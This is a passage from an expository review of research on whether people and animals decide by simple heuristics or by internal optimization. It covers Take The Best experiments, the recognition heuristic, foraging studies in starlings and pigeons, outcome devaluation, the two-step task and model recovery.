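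When people recall cues from memory, there are no clicks to record, so researchers can use response times to test which strategy they follow. Someone using Take The Best should take longer when more cues fail to separate the options. Bröder and Gaissmaier (2007), in *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, reanalyzed five experiments with 415 participants and ran a new one. Among people whose choices fitted Take The Best, response times rose steadily with the number of cues the rule required. The number of cues also explained response times better than the difficulty of the decision or the similarity of the options did.

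Brain imaging could in principle help show which facts a person retrieves, if different kinds of facts activate different regions. But activity in a region does not show how the person combines them, so researchers would still need to compare the activity with the predictions of specific strategies.

### When information is costly

If people use simple rules to save time and money, they should use them more when information takes more time or money to get. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews evidence that they do. Rieskamp and Hoffrage found that people under time pressure looked up less information and compared companies one cue at a time. This search pattern fits Take The Best, but also several other rules.

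In one of Bröder's 2000 experiments, 13 of 20 players fitted Take The Best when cues were expensive and 8 of 20 when they were cheap. *An Analysis of Ecological and Social Rationality*, a dissertation on the heuristic, calculates that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 11 percent of the time. Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, put the share of players who fit the heuristic at only about 15 percent in Bröder's conditions with cheaper or free information, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Bröder let players buy cues only in order of validity, so they could not violate the heuristic's search rule.

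Newell and Shanks let players buy four cues in any order, at a penny each. A correct choice earned ten pence in one condition, which made the cues relatively cheap, and five pence in the others. The first four rows of the table show how many players looked up cues in order of validity and rarely bought another after one had distinguished between the companies. The last two rows come from a second study, by Newell, Weston and Shanks, which used slightly different criteria.

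| Version of the game | Players | Followed Take The Best |
|---|---|---|
| Four cues, relatively cheap | 8 | 0 |
| Four cues, relatively expensive | 8 | 1 |
| Four expensive cues, players told the ranking | 12 | 4 |
| The same, with no element of chance | 24 | 11 |
| Six cues, players told the ranking | 24 | 8 |
| Two cues, players told the ranking | 24 | 8 |

Newell and Shanks report that 75 percent of players followed the rule in the version without chance. That figure seems to cover only the 16 who ranked and looked up the cues correctly, and to include one who mostly guessed.

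Many players broke the stopping rule even though it cost them money. In the version without chance, one player bought every cue in every trial and earned £0.75. Another stopped at the first cue that separated the companies and earned £3.47 with the same accuracy. But the payoffs favored buying few cues more than following Take The Best in particular. Newell and Shanks calculated that a player would expect to earn £3.50 with Take The Best, £3.00 by guessing without buying anything, and £1.20 by buying everything.

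Some players said they bought extra cues because the company with the better cues sometimes lost. When Newell and Shanks removed chance, players bought unneeded cues in about 25 percent of trials instead of 44 percent. The dissertation suggests that people may also buy extra cues because they think it foolish to pick a stock based on one fact.

Neither reason made the second cue worth buying in the two-cue game, where the first cue had a validity of 0.80 and the second 0.60. If the first cue favors company A and the second favors B, A is still 2.7 times as likely as B to be the right answer, assuming the cues are independent. So once the first cue favors one company, the second can't change the best choice. Bröder and Newell report that 38 percent of players bought it anyway.

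People also depart from the search rule, though for a better reason. A cue with high validity is of little use if it rarely separates the options. Its success also depends on its discrimination rate, the share of pairs in which it does separate them. If the person guesses in the other pairs, then

success = validity × discrimination rate + ½ × (1 − discrimination rate).

A cue with a validity of 0.9 that separates a tenth of the pairs gives 54 percent correct answers if the person guesses on the rest, while one with a validity of 0.75 that separates half of them gives 62.5 percent. Newell and colleagues found in 2004 that players with enough practice tended to look up cues in order of this success rate. Take The Best, as Gigerenzer's group defined it, orders cues by validity instead, but a person can still use a simple rule with cues ordered by success.

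High prices might make people buy less information regardless of its value, so Bröder and colleagues kept the price of cues constant and changed the payoffs, making Take The Best more profitable in some conditions and weighted addition more profitable in others. Across 11 conditions in which the game was new to the players, the share using Take The Best rose with its relative payoff, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that many people choose strategies according to their payoffs, although in every condition a substantial minority used the less profitable one.

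### When people rely on memory

Critics can object that Take The Best was originally a model of judgments from memory, whereas the stock-market game displays the facts on a screen. In 2003 Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had people memorize details, such as clothing, about the suspects in an invented crime. The participants then read witness reports that showed which details mattered most, and judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Bröder and Newell report that Take The Best is much more common in such tasks than when people read the details from a screen. It is less common when people have memorized pictures instead of words, perhaps because pictures make it easier to recall several details together.

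Distraction made Take The Best less common when people saw the cues on a screen, but more common when they had to recall the cues from memory. In one screen-based experiment, 60 percent of undistracted players used Take The Best, which paid slightly better than the alternative. Only 26 percent did among players who also had to count how often the number nine occurred in a stream of digits.

Bröder and Newell conclude that retrieving facts takes effort but combining a few facts already in view takes very little. When the facts were shown on a screen, the hard part was working out which strategy earned more, and distraction interfered with that. This fits the finding that, in games where Take The Best earned more, the people who used it scored slightly higher on intelligence tests. These results count against the common assumption that people use simple rules because adding up cues is too hard.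 But the experiments used at most six cues and three options, and adding up cues may become difficult in more complex decisions.

### One process or a set of strategies

Gigerenzer's group describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of separate heuristics. Other researchers think a single adjustable process could produce the same behavior. In one account, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, much as in the sequential test described earlier for colonies. The threshold can vary by person and task.

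The cues in the stock-market game show how this works. A cue with validity *v* multiplies the odds in favor of one company by *v*/(1 − *v*), so it provides ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) units of evidence if the cues are independent. The four cues, with validities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, are worth 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.80 units. Suppose a player checks them in that order:

- With a threshold of 0.5, any cue that separates the companies is enough, so the player follows Take The Best.
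- With a threshold of 1.5, no single cue is enough, so the player keeps buying after the first one that separates the companies.
- With a threshold of 5, even all four cues together are not enough. The player buys everything and chooses the company with more evidence, which is weighted addition.

A high threshold could explain why so many players buy more cues than Take The Best requires. When players stop buying could distinguish the two accounts. With a threshold of 1, a player should stop after either of the two best cues but continue after a weaker one, whereas someone using Take The Best should stop after any cue that separates the companies, however weak.

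Bröder and Newell think the existing data do not clearly favor either account, because a switch between strategies can look like a change of threshold. They report one comparison, by Newell, Collins and Lee, in which a threshold model described individual players better than simpler models, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. Response times do not distinguish the two accounts, because a person who accumulates evidence one cue at a time should also take longer when the first cues are tied.

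A more radical alternative, parallel constraint satisfaction, holds that people automatically combine all the available cues at once, in a network that links each cue to the options it favors. Each cue strengthens the options it favors, the options suppress each other, and the leading option strengthens the cues that support it. The network settles when most of its parts agree. In the earlier example, one cue (a soccer team) favors city A, while three (a rail line, a state capital and a university) favor city B. As B gains the lead, the person should start to regard the soccer team as a less reliable cue.

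In *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008) point out that heuristics lack this feedback. A person using Take The Best treats a cue's validity as fixed, whatever the other cues indicate. Researchers can therefore ask people to rate the cues before and during a decision and see whether the ratings shift toward the leading option. Ratings given after the choice would be weaker evidence, because people may adjust them to justify what they chose.

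Bröder and Gaissmaier found a steady rise in response times, which is hard to explain if everyone combines all the cues at once. But they found it in people whose choices already fitted Take The Best and who were working from memory. Others may combine cues in parallel, especially when they can see all of them.

### Tests of the recognition heuristic

The recognition heuristic has a simpler version of the same problem. Someone who has heard of Berlin but not of another German city may choose Berlin as the larger from recognition alone, or because they know, as Oppenheimer (2003) notes most people who recognize Berlin do, that it is one of Germany's largest cities. Almost any model of judgment predicts this choice, so a better test uses places that people recognize but know to be small.

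According to the recognition heuristic, recognition alone determines the choice, and no further knowledge can reverse it. *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions* reports that Goldstein and Gigerenzer objected to one test of this claim because it displayed the additional cues to participants, whereas they had proposed the heuristic for judgments from memory. But Bröder and Newell describe a study by Pachur, Bröder and Marewski in which participants relied on memory and natural recognition, which was a highly valid cue. Additional knowledge still affected the decisions of half the participants.

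Benjamin Hilbig and colleagues use multinomial models to estimate how often people rely on recognition alone. These models split each answer into a series of possible steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose that a person recognizes one of two cities. With probability *r*, they choose it because they recognize it. Otherwise they use other knowledge, which gives the right answer with probability *k*. They will then choose the recognized city with probability

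*r* + (1 − *r*)*k* when it is the right answer, and

*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*) when it is the wrong one.

These two probabilities add up to 1 + *r*. If a person chooses the recognized city in 85 percent of the pairs where it is right and 65 percent of the pairs where it is wrong, *r* is 0.85 + 0.65 − 1, or 0.5. If the recognized city is right in 80 percent of pairs, this person chooses it 81 percent of the time overall. They use the heuristic only half the time, but someone who saw only the 81 percent could easily conclude that they nearly always use it.

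The calculation assumes that other knowledge is equally accurate in both kinds of pairs. If people mostly know facts that make a city seem large, their knowledge will favor the recognized city even when that city is the smaller one. The estimate of *r* will then be too high and exaggerate the use of the heuristic.

Gigerenzer and Brighton criticized the evidence against the recognition heuristic and the methods used to obtain it. In *Homo heuristicus outnumbered*, Hilbig and Richter used a multinomial model to reanalyze the data that Gigerenzer and Brighton had discussed. They again found that simple heuristics do not describe how most people make these judgments. People clearly use recognition as a cue, but the evidence that they usually ignore all other information is weak.

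### Choosing a strategy

If people have several strategies, something must determine which one they use. Without a theory of how this happens, the toolbox account is hard to test, because researchers can explain almost any choice afterward by naming a strategy that fits it. The threshold account has a similar gap unless it specifies how people set the threshold.

People may learn from results which strategy to use. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists*, describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which people judged which of two firms was more creditworthy and learned after each choice whether they were right. When Take The Best was the more accurate strategy, its use rose from under 30 percent to about 70 percent within an hour or so. Its use fell when weighted addition was more accurate.

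Rieskamp and Otto explain this with a model of reinforcement learning, in which people become more likely to use strategies that have succeeded. In a simple version, each payoff adds to the strength of the strategy that earned it, and people choose strategies in proportion to their strengths. Such a learner can be slow to change. For example, if weighted addition has a strength of 80 and Take The Best has a strength of 20, the learner uses Take The Best 20 percent of the time. If conditions then change so that Take The Best earns 1.1 points per choice and weighted addition earns 1, the learner will still use Take The Best only about 21 percent of the time after another 80 choices.

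Real people show similar inertia. When Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs after 80 trials, most players kept their old strategy, and a hint about the change helped only slightly. Bröder and Newell suggest that people think about how to decide at the start of a task and then follow a routine. This would explain why distraction impairs the initial choice of strategy, and why decisions become much faster after the first 10 to 20 trials. Reinforcement learning explains the inertia without assuming deliberate thought, but the effect of distraction suggests that choosing a strategy requires attention.

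People also differ widely in the same game. Bröder and colleagues found that none of the 15 personality measures they tried predicted which strategy a person preferred. The differences may not be stable, since the same person can switch when the task changes. In Newell and Shanks's game without chance, 11 of 24 players gave Take The Best's answer on all eight pairs where that answer was wrong. When the same players saw those pairs on paper, with all the cues visible and free, only 2 did.

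*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* calculates which strategies people ought to use by looking for the best compromise between the quality of a decision and the effort of making it. The paper reports that this search produced both Take The Best and weighted addition as the best strategies under some conditions, and it tests the method's predictions on more than 2,300 people. Even if people use the strategies the method predicts, they need some simpler way to find them, because calculating the best strategy for each decision would take far more effort than the strategy saves.

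In many real decisions, people also can't learn from results. Leiser and Schatzberg note that traffic judges have no clear standard for whether a sentence was right. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that doctors rarely get feedback and mostly apply rules they learned in medical school. The London magistrates may have picked up their habits from colleagues. Researchers could test this by following new magistrates from their first cases to see whether their decisions become more like their colleagues' decisions.

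## Experiments that tell a rule of thumb from internal optimization

An animal that follows a good rule acts much like one that optimizes in the conditions that shaped the rule, so recording more of its choices there reveals little about the mechanism. Researchers need a situation in which the two animals would act differently. Vaughan created one for pigeons by making the key with the higher local rate of reward the worse choice overall. Researchers have also looked beyond choices by recording which cues people looked up and how hunting dragonflies moved their heads.

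The experiment also has to distinguish the rule from an optimizer with realistic limits. In *Interval Timing and Optimal Foraging*, Bateson (2003) describes an experiment by Brunner and Kacelnik in which starlings got food at fixed intervals until the patch suddenly ran out. A bird with a perfect clock should leave as soon as an item is overdue. The starlings pecked most when food was due, but they kept trying until about 1.5 times the interval had passed.

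A starling that waits a fixed multiple of the usual interval between food items before leaving a patch could be following a crude rule or optimizing. Its sense of time is imprecise, and its errors grow in proportion to the interval. If it leaves too early it misses a food item, but if it leaves too late it loses only a little time, so it does best to wait longer than the usual interval by a fixed proportion. Making travel between patches take more time or effort could separate the two explanations. An optimizer should then wait longer before leaving, while a bird using a fixed multiple should not.

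### Irrelevant recent experience

Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, gave birds recent experience that an optimizer would ignore. Six caged starlings "traveled" by flying back and forth between two perches, then hopped on a third perch to get food. Each item took more hops than the one before; the items arrived after totals of 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 and 54 hops. A bird could leave at any time and travel again, which reset the feeder. A computer randomly set each trip to either 5 or 60 flights.

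Because the trips came in random order, the length of one gave no information about the next. A bird that maximizes its long-run rate of intake should therefore take the same number of items after short and long trips. If we assume for simplicity that every flight and every hop takes the same time, a bird that always takes four items gets 8 items over one short and one long trip. It makes 65 flights and 28 hops to get them, so its rate is 8.6 items per 100 movements. A bird that takes three items after short trips and four after long ones gets 8.1 per 100 movements.

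All six birds took more food after a long trip, by an average of about 0.8 items. Earlier trips had no detectable effect.

One possible reason is that a bird digests more food during a long trip and so has more room for the next meal. Cuthill and Kacelnik's team tested this on six other starlings with a feeder that gave an item every five hops, up to five items. A bird with limited room should still take less after a short trip, whereas a rate-maximizer should always take all five. The birds took all five on more than 85 percent of visits, regardless of the length of the trip.

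These results rule out a bird that understands the experiment and calculates the best policy for it, but not an optimizer with mistaken expectations. If travel conditions persist for a while but change over time, a long trip predicts another long one. After a long trip, the bird should then stay longer, because conditions may improve before it leaves. Cuthill and colleagues show that responding to recent trips is the best policy in such an environment.

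A simple memory rule also fits the results. The bird could follow the marginal value theorem but weight the last trip heavily when it estimates travel time. In the researchers' calculations, responding partly to recent trips did better overall than always using the average, across environments that changed at widely different speeds. The rule could therefore suit a bird that does not know how quickly conditions change.

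The rule probably needs two kinds of memory. A single running average that gives half the weight to the last trip gives a quarter to the trip before it. That earlier trip should then have changed the birds' intake by about 0.4 items, but the measured effect was close to zero. Remembering only the last trip would fit this result but not that of a follow-up experiment. In Cuthill and colleagues' *Starlings (Sturnus vulgaris) exploiting patches* (1994), the travel distance stayed constant for a long period and then changed. The birds needed about six cycles of travel and feeding to settle at a new level, whereas birds that remembered only the last trip would have adjusted after one.

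Bateson describes a model, proposed by Todd and Kacelnik, in which a bird estimates trip length by combining its last trip with a long-term record. Suppose the last trip provides 40 percent of the estimate and the record provides the rest, and each new trip replaces a fifth of the record. The last trip then has a total weight of 52 percent, including its share of the record, and the one before it only about 10 percent. An effect that small would have been hard to detect in the 1990 experiment. After six trips of a new length, the estimate has moved 84 percent of the way to the new value.

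Todd and Kacelnik also found direct evidence for both kinds of memory in pigeons. They gave the birds two mixtures of travel times with different averages, both of which included trips of 1 and 13 seconds. After identical trips, the pigeons took more food in the mixture with the longer average. In that mixture, they also took more after longer trips.

In a 1994 experiment that Nonacs included in a survey of studies, 11 of 12 starlings left at the predicted time. This is weak evidence that they calculated an average, because when every trip has the same length, the last trip equals the average and a bird relying on either will do equally well.

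An earlier experiment by Kacelnik and Todd is evidence against the idea that pigeons simply average their trip lengths. Trips averaged 95 seconds in every condition, but the pigeons took the most food when every trip was the same length and the least when trips had one of two very different lengths. A bird that calculated the average would have behaved the same way in both cases. Kacelnik and Todd suggest that a pigeon instead recalls one past trip at random. Because memory is less precise for long trips than for short ones, a recalled trip tends to be shorter than average when trip lengths vary.

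In some of the 2026 sessions run by Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues, one platform stood on the ground and the other was 75 centimeters up, so a pigeon had an easy trip down and a hard trip back. This layout could also help show whether pigeons respond to the trip they have just made or anticipate the next one. They should stay longer on the high platform in the first case and on the low platform in the second.

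### Familiar options in new pairs

An animal that stores the value of each option should be able to compare options it has never seen together. Belke tested this in 1992 by training pigeons on two pairs of keys with variable-interval schedules. In one pair, the average delay before a reward became available was 20 seconds on key A and 40 on key B. In the other, it was 40 seconds on key C and 80 on key D. Belke then offered the pigeons a choice between B and C.

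A bird that had learned the schedules should have had no preference between B and C, because their average delays were the same. Melioration predicts a different result because it depends on local rates of reward, which are the same for both keys in a pair if the bird matches.

| Key | Average delay | Rewards available per minute | Share of time spent on it | Rewards per minute spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
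| A | 20 s | 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 |
| B | 40 s | 1.5 | 1/3 | 4.5 |
| C | 40 s | 1.5 | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| D | 80 s | 0.75 | 1/3 | 2.25 |

A bird that stored these local rates should prefer B, but the pigeons consistently chose C. This is evidence that they compared neither the schedules nor the local rates.

Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne (1996), in *Value transfer in concurrent-schedule discriminations by pigeons*, point out that habit could explain this choice. C was the better key in its pair and B the worse key in its own, so the birds had learned to peck C more than its partner and B less. To remove this difference, they trained eight pigeons with average delays of 20 seconds on A and 80 on B, and 40 seconds on C and 80 on D. They then offered a choice between B and D, the worse keys in the two pairs.

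The pigeons preferred B. Habit is an unlikely reason, because B had received only about 40 percent of the birds' pecks at B and D during training. Zentall and colleagues think some of the value of the rich key A had transferred to B. Melioration also predicts this preference, since the local rate would be 3.75 rewards per minute on B and 2.25 on D.

An earlier experiment by the same group helps separate these two explanations. When pigeons learned that pecking the richer option no longer produced food, they stopped preferring the poorer option they had seen beside it. This fits the idea that the poorer option had value because it signaled the richer one, since a stored local rate for the poorer option would not have changed.

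A rule about when to switch keys may explain results like Belke's. In *The active time model of concurrent choice*, a bird decides whether to stay or switch using only the time since its last peck. Just after a peck, the key it pecked is unlikely to have another reward ready, so the other key is usually more likely to have one. The model reproduces pigeons' choices in several experiments with new pairs, and it fits the data better than melioration and two other models do. The bird must learn a different tendency to switch for each key, but it needs no overall value for any of them.

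No single explanation here clearly accounts for both Belke's result and that of Zentall and colleagues. An optimizer could also have trouble with unfamiliar pairs if it had learned each key's value only when that key was paired with one particular other key. The tests are therefore better evidence against the storage of particular quantities, such as local rates in Belke's case, than against internal optimization in general.

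### Changing the value of an outcome

A more direct test is to change what an outcome is worth and see whether the animal changes its behavior before it has tried the action again. Adams and Dickinson pioneered this method, called outcome devaluation, with rats in the early 1980s. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard version. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and a second lever for pellets of another. The researchers pair one flavor with illness, away from the levers, and then let the rat press both levers without giving it any food.

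One possible mechanism is to store a single value for each lever and update it after each press:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value),

where *α* is the learning rate. This is model-free learning, because the rat does not need a model of what each lever produces. If both flavors were equally good during training, both levers have the same stored value. Illness away from the levers does not change either value, so the rat should press both equally.

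A model-based rat represents which flavor each lever produces and chooses by that flavor's current value, so it should avoid the lever for the devalued food. The test has to take place without food, because a model-free rat could otherwise learn from the unpleasant pellets. The second lever shows whether the illness changed the rat's preference or just made it less eager to press anything.

Rats avoid the devalued option early in training, so stored lever values cannot be the only mechanism. This is good evidence that the rat represents a specific outcome, which is part of internal optimization. It does not show that the rat compares many options or plans several steps ahead, because a chain of associations from the lever to the flavor to nausea would produce the same behavior.

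Another possibility lies between stored values and full planning. A rat in a maze could store where each path eventually leads, without remembering the steps in between, and combine this with the current value of each destination. It would respond immediately if the food at one destination became unpleasant. But if someone rerouted a path halfway along, it would have to learn the new destination by experience. Changing the route is therefore a better test for planning than devaluing the food.

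After extensive training under some conditions, rats no longer adjust to devaluation and keep pressing for food they don't want. Researchers have interpreted this as a shift from model-based to model-free control. Studies have also found that the two kinds of behavior depend on different brain regions, which suggests that separate mechanisms produce them.

A shift like this could make sense, because a stored value becomes more reliable with practice. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every press earns a reward worth 1, a stored value that starts at zero reaches 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50. By then, planning adds almost nothing as long as conditions stay the same. An overtrained rat that fails the test may therefore still be able to represent outcomes but no longer use that ability when pressing the lever.

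### Changing the path to a reward

In a devaluation experiment, researchers can test behavior only briefly after devaluing the outcome. The two-step task is designed to distinguish planning from model-free learning on every trial. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used it with people in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*.

A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to screen *a* on 70 percent of trials and to screen *b* on the rest, and these probabilities are reversed for B. Each screen offers two more options, each of which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

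Trials with a rare transition distinguish a simple model-free learner from a planner. Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at *b* and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to repeat it. A planner learns that *b* is better than expected and knows that B usually leads there. If the planner's estimated chance of a reward at *b* rises by 10 percentage points, its estimate for A rises by 3 points and its estimate for B by 7, so it becomes more likely to switch to B.

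Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both planning and model-free learning. A brain signal that researchers had associated with model-free learning also reflected both, in proportions that matched those in the choices. This is evidence against a clean division between a planning system and a habit system.

The task gives people little reason to plan, however. If *p* is the probability of the common transition and Δ is the difference between the screens in the chance of a reward, the right first choice raises the chance of a reward by

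(2*p* − 1)Δ.

With *p* = 0.7 and a difference of 10 percentage points, the gain is only 4 points. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner was rewarded on 55.7 percent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 percent. Choosing at random throughout was rewarded on 50 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning does not increase rewards in this task.

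Animals may not bother with a complex strategy that brings so little benefit, so Akam and colleagues considered a simpler version of the task in which planning is worthwhile. The common transition occurs 80 percent of the time, and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The right first choice now raises the chance of a reward by 36 percentage points. The simulated planner earned a reward on 64.9 percent of trials, compared with 59.4 percent for the model-free learner.

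This version can make the model-free learner look like a planner in the usual analysis. That analysis measures how often a person repeats the first choice after each kind of trial, but the kind of trial is also correlated with whether that choice was right. The table shows this correlation for someone who makes the right first choice half the time.

| Transition and result | Share of these trials in which the first choice was right |
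|---|---|
| Common, rewarded | 80% |
| Common, unrewarded | 20% |
| Rare, rewarded | 20% |
| Rare, unrewarded | 80% |

A model-free learner tends to make the right choice when it already values that option highly, and so is likely to repeat it. This raises how often it repeats a choice after rare, unrewarded trials, relative to rare, rewarded ones, above what its learning rule alone would produce. In the analysis, this looks like planning, although the learner ignores transitions. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct the error by also accounting for whether each choice was right.

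That correction does not help with two other strategies. One of them, "reward-as-cue," uses the result of the last trial as a signal for what to do next:

- After a reward at *a* or no reward at *b*, choose A.
- After a reward at *b* or no reward at *a*, choose B.

Someone who follows this rule switches after a rare, rewarded trial, just as a planner does. The rule makes the right first choice about 80 percent of the time, apart from the trials just after the screens swap. It therefore earns a reward on about

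0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 32 = 60.8 percent of trials,

which is slightly more than the model-free learner earns. An animal could learn the four responses by trial and error, without knowing where A and B lead.

The other imitator keeps an estimate of which screen is currently better and makes a fixed choice for each possibility. It behaves very much like a planner. Both imitators do better than ordinary model-free learning, so an animal with long training has a reason to adopt them.

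The original result for people is less open to this objection. Akam and colleagues think there is strong evidence that people plan when researchers have explained the task in advance. But they suggest that people could replace planning with one of these rules after enough practice. Reversing the common transitions could reveal this change. A planner who knew about the reversal would change choices at once, while someone with fixed responses would first have to unlearn them.

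In a 2025 experiment, Held and colleagues varied how useful planning was. Their version of the task had different starting states, and rewards from one could guide choices in another only if people considered how the states connected. Some people trained with starting states that often repeated, so they could repeat actions that had worked. Others trained with starting states that often alternated, and they planned more in a later test. This suggests that people learn when planning is worth the effort, although they could do so by a simple rule, such as planning more after planning has led to rewards.

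A task can also fail to detect planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) compared people with damage to part of the frontal lobe with two control groups. None of the groups showed evidence of model-based planning in the two-step task, though all chose better than chance. In a board game, Four-in-a-Row, the patients searched less far ahead and tended to overlook relevant information, a difference that the two-step task alone would not have revealed.

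### Checking the analysis on simulated subjects

Because a rule of thumb can imitate optimization, researchers need to test their analysis before they apply it to real choices. In a test called model recovery, they write a program for each candidate mechanism and run it on the same task, for the same number of trials, as a real subject. They then analyze the simulated choices as if they did not know which program had made them. The analysis is useful only if it usually identifies the right program.

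The strength of the evidence depends on how often the analysis mistakes one candidate for another. Suppose it classifies 95 percent of simulated planners as planners, but also 80 percent of simulated reward-as-cue learners. If it classifies a real animal as a planner, the odds that the animal is a planner rather than a reward-as-cue learner rise by a factor of only 95/80, or about 1.2. If the analysis misclassified only 5 percent of reward-as-cue learners, the factor would be 19.

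In a related check called parameter recovery, researchers often simulate a model with known settings and see whether the analysis recovers them. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* used the two-step task to estimate how much weight each person gave to planning. In simulations, the true and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.82, so differences in the true weights accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the estimates. The estimates are therefore fairly informative if people mix planning with model-free learning, but these simulations do not show whether someone using reward-as-cue would get a high planning weight by mistake.

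Model recovery is also limited to the mechanisms that researchers think to include. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem* found that models based on the theorem fitted the animals' departures better than the giving-up-time and fixed-number rules did. That is evidence against those two rules, but not against an incremental rule like Waage's. To exclude it, researchers would have to add it to the comparison and show that their analysis could distinguish it from the theorem in simulated data.

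## When selection favors general optimization over specialized rules

Experiments can show which mechanism an animal uses, but not why it has that one. Better choices often add only a little to an animal's fitness, and selection favors the mechanism that produces them only if that gain exceeds the fitness lost to building and running it.

Janetos and Cole gave an example from mate choice in *Imperfectly optimal animals* (1981). A female meets up to five males one at a time, and each male's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If she uses a fixed threshold *t*, she accepts the first male above it and settles for the fifth if none of the first four qualifies. The average quality of her mate is then

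(1 − *t*⁴)(1 + *t*)/2 + *t*⁴/2.

The first term covers the cases where one of the first four males qualifies, and the second covers those where she has to take the fifth. The best threshold is 0.669, which gives an average of 0.767.

She can do slightly better by lowering her standard as she runs out of males. The best rule of this kind starts at 0.742 and drops to 0.695, 0.625 and finally 0.5. If she can return to a male she has already seen, she can inspect all five and pick the best.

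| Rule | Average quality of mate | Average number of males visited |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.767 | 2.6 |
| Falling threshold | 0.775 | 2.7 |
| Best of five, with return | 0.833 | 5 |

In Janetos and Cole's genetic model, such gaps correspond to selective advantages of about 0.6 percent and 4 percent. Under the simple inheritance that the phenotypic gambit assumes, a strategy takes about 1,500 generations to spread from 1 to 99 percent of the population with the smaller advantage, and about 230 with the larger. Even the smaller advantage could therefore matter in a large population if the better rule did not reduce fitness in other ways.

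But a female who inspects all five males makes almost twice as many visits as one with a fixed threshold. If each visit loses her the equivalent of 0.028 units of mate quality, the two rules do equally well. If she loses more than that per visit, the fixed threshold is better, even before we count the trip back to the chosen male and the memory needed to find him.

A fixed threshold has to suit the males available, however. If quality ranges from 0 to 1 in half of all years but only from 0 to 0.5 in the others, the best single threshold is about 0.39 and gives an average of 0.53. Picking the best of five gives 0.625 without any adjustment, so the fixed threshold's shortfall has grown from 8 percent to 15 percent. A female who could use a single cue to tell poor years from good ones, and halved her threshold in poor years, would average 0.58, recovering about half of that shortfall.

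### Conditions that favor flexible mechanisms

Selection is more likely to favor a flexible mechanism if it serves many tasks. Suppose that the specialized rule for each task lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit, while a general mechanism lowers it by 10 units, plus 0.2 units per task because it does each one slightly worse. For *n* tasks, the specialized rules lower fitness by *n* units and the general mechanism lowers it by 10 + 0.2*n*, so selection favors the general mechanism in an animal with 13 or more tasks. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any animal.

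The environment also has to change in a way that the animal can learn about. According to Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, theorists agree that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. A model by Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens separates two quantities that the word "change" can blur together. In simplified form, let *f* be the probability that the usual best action is best this time, and *q* the probability that the animal's own experience points to the best action. If the right action is worth 1 unit and learning costs *k* units, learning pays when

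*q* − *k* > *f*.

With *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.1, an animal should learn if the usual action is right 60 percent of the time, but not if it is right 95 percent. If the world changes so fast that experience is no better a guide to the right action than a coin toss, learning cannot be worthwhile.

The remaining condition is that computation takes little energy. Brains use a lot of it. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20 percent of energy use at rest (Kawecki, *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*).

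Even when learning helps, a simple form of it may be enough. In Eliassen and colleagues' simulations of patch leaving, foragers that learned the quality of the habitat from a running average did almost as well as foragers that knew it without having to learn it, so a more sophisticated way of learning the average would have gained them little. Learning did worse than a fixed threshold when food declined during the season, because early sampling reduced the foragers' intake while food was still plentiful.

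### Energy reserves as a memory

A body part that an animal needs anyway can sometimes give it the benefits of learning. Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018), in *Trust your gut*, modeled an animal trying to survive about 100 days of winter, divided into 2,000 steps of roughly an hour. Food is plentiful in some periods and scarce in others, and the animal cannot see which kind it is in. Foraging harder brings in more food but exposes the animal to predators, which catch fat animals more easily.

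A Bayesian learner keeps an estimate of the probability that food is currently plentiful. In the standard version of the model, an hour of full-time foraging yields food with probability 0.7 when food is plentiful and 0.3 when it is scarce. Each find therefore multiplies the odds that food is plentiful by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. The learner also has to allow for the chance that conditions have just changed.

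The alternative is to respond only to current energy reserves. These work as a memory because they rise when food is plentiful and fall when it is scarce. For example, an animal that forages at 40 percent of full intensity gains about 0.5 units of energy an hour in good periods and loses about 0.3 in bad ones. After 50 hours, its reserves would be more than 40 units higher in a good period than in a bad one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

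Higginson and colleagues calculated the best policy for each kind of animal and compared their chances of surviving the winter. In most conditions the difference was less than 1 percent, and in the standard version it was 0.04 percent. An extra risk of death of about one in several million per hour would cancel that 0.04 percent advantage.

In one model, the reserve-based strategy carried an arbitrary survival penalty, Bayesian learning carried twice that penalty, and a fixed assumption about food carried none. The benefit of learning outweighed its penalty mainly when conditions differed greatly and changed fairly quickly, and in some cases when they differed only slightly and changed rarely. The reserve-based strategy was best when good and bad periods were about equally common and did not change too fast. When food was nearly always plentiful or nearly always scarce, the fixed assumption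 was best.

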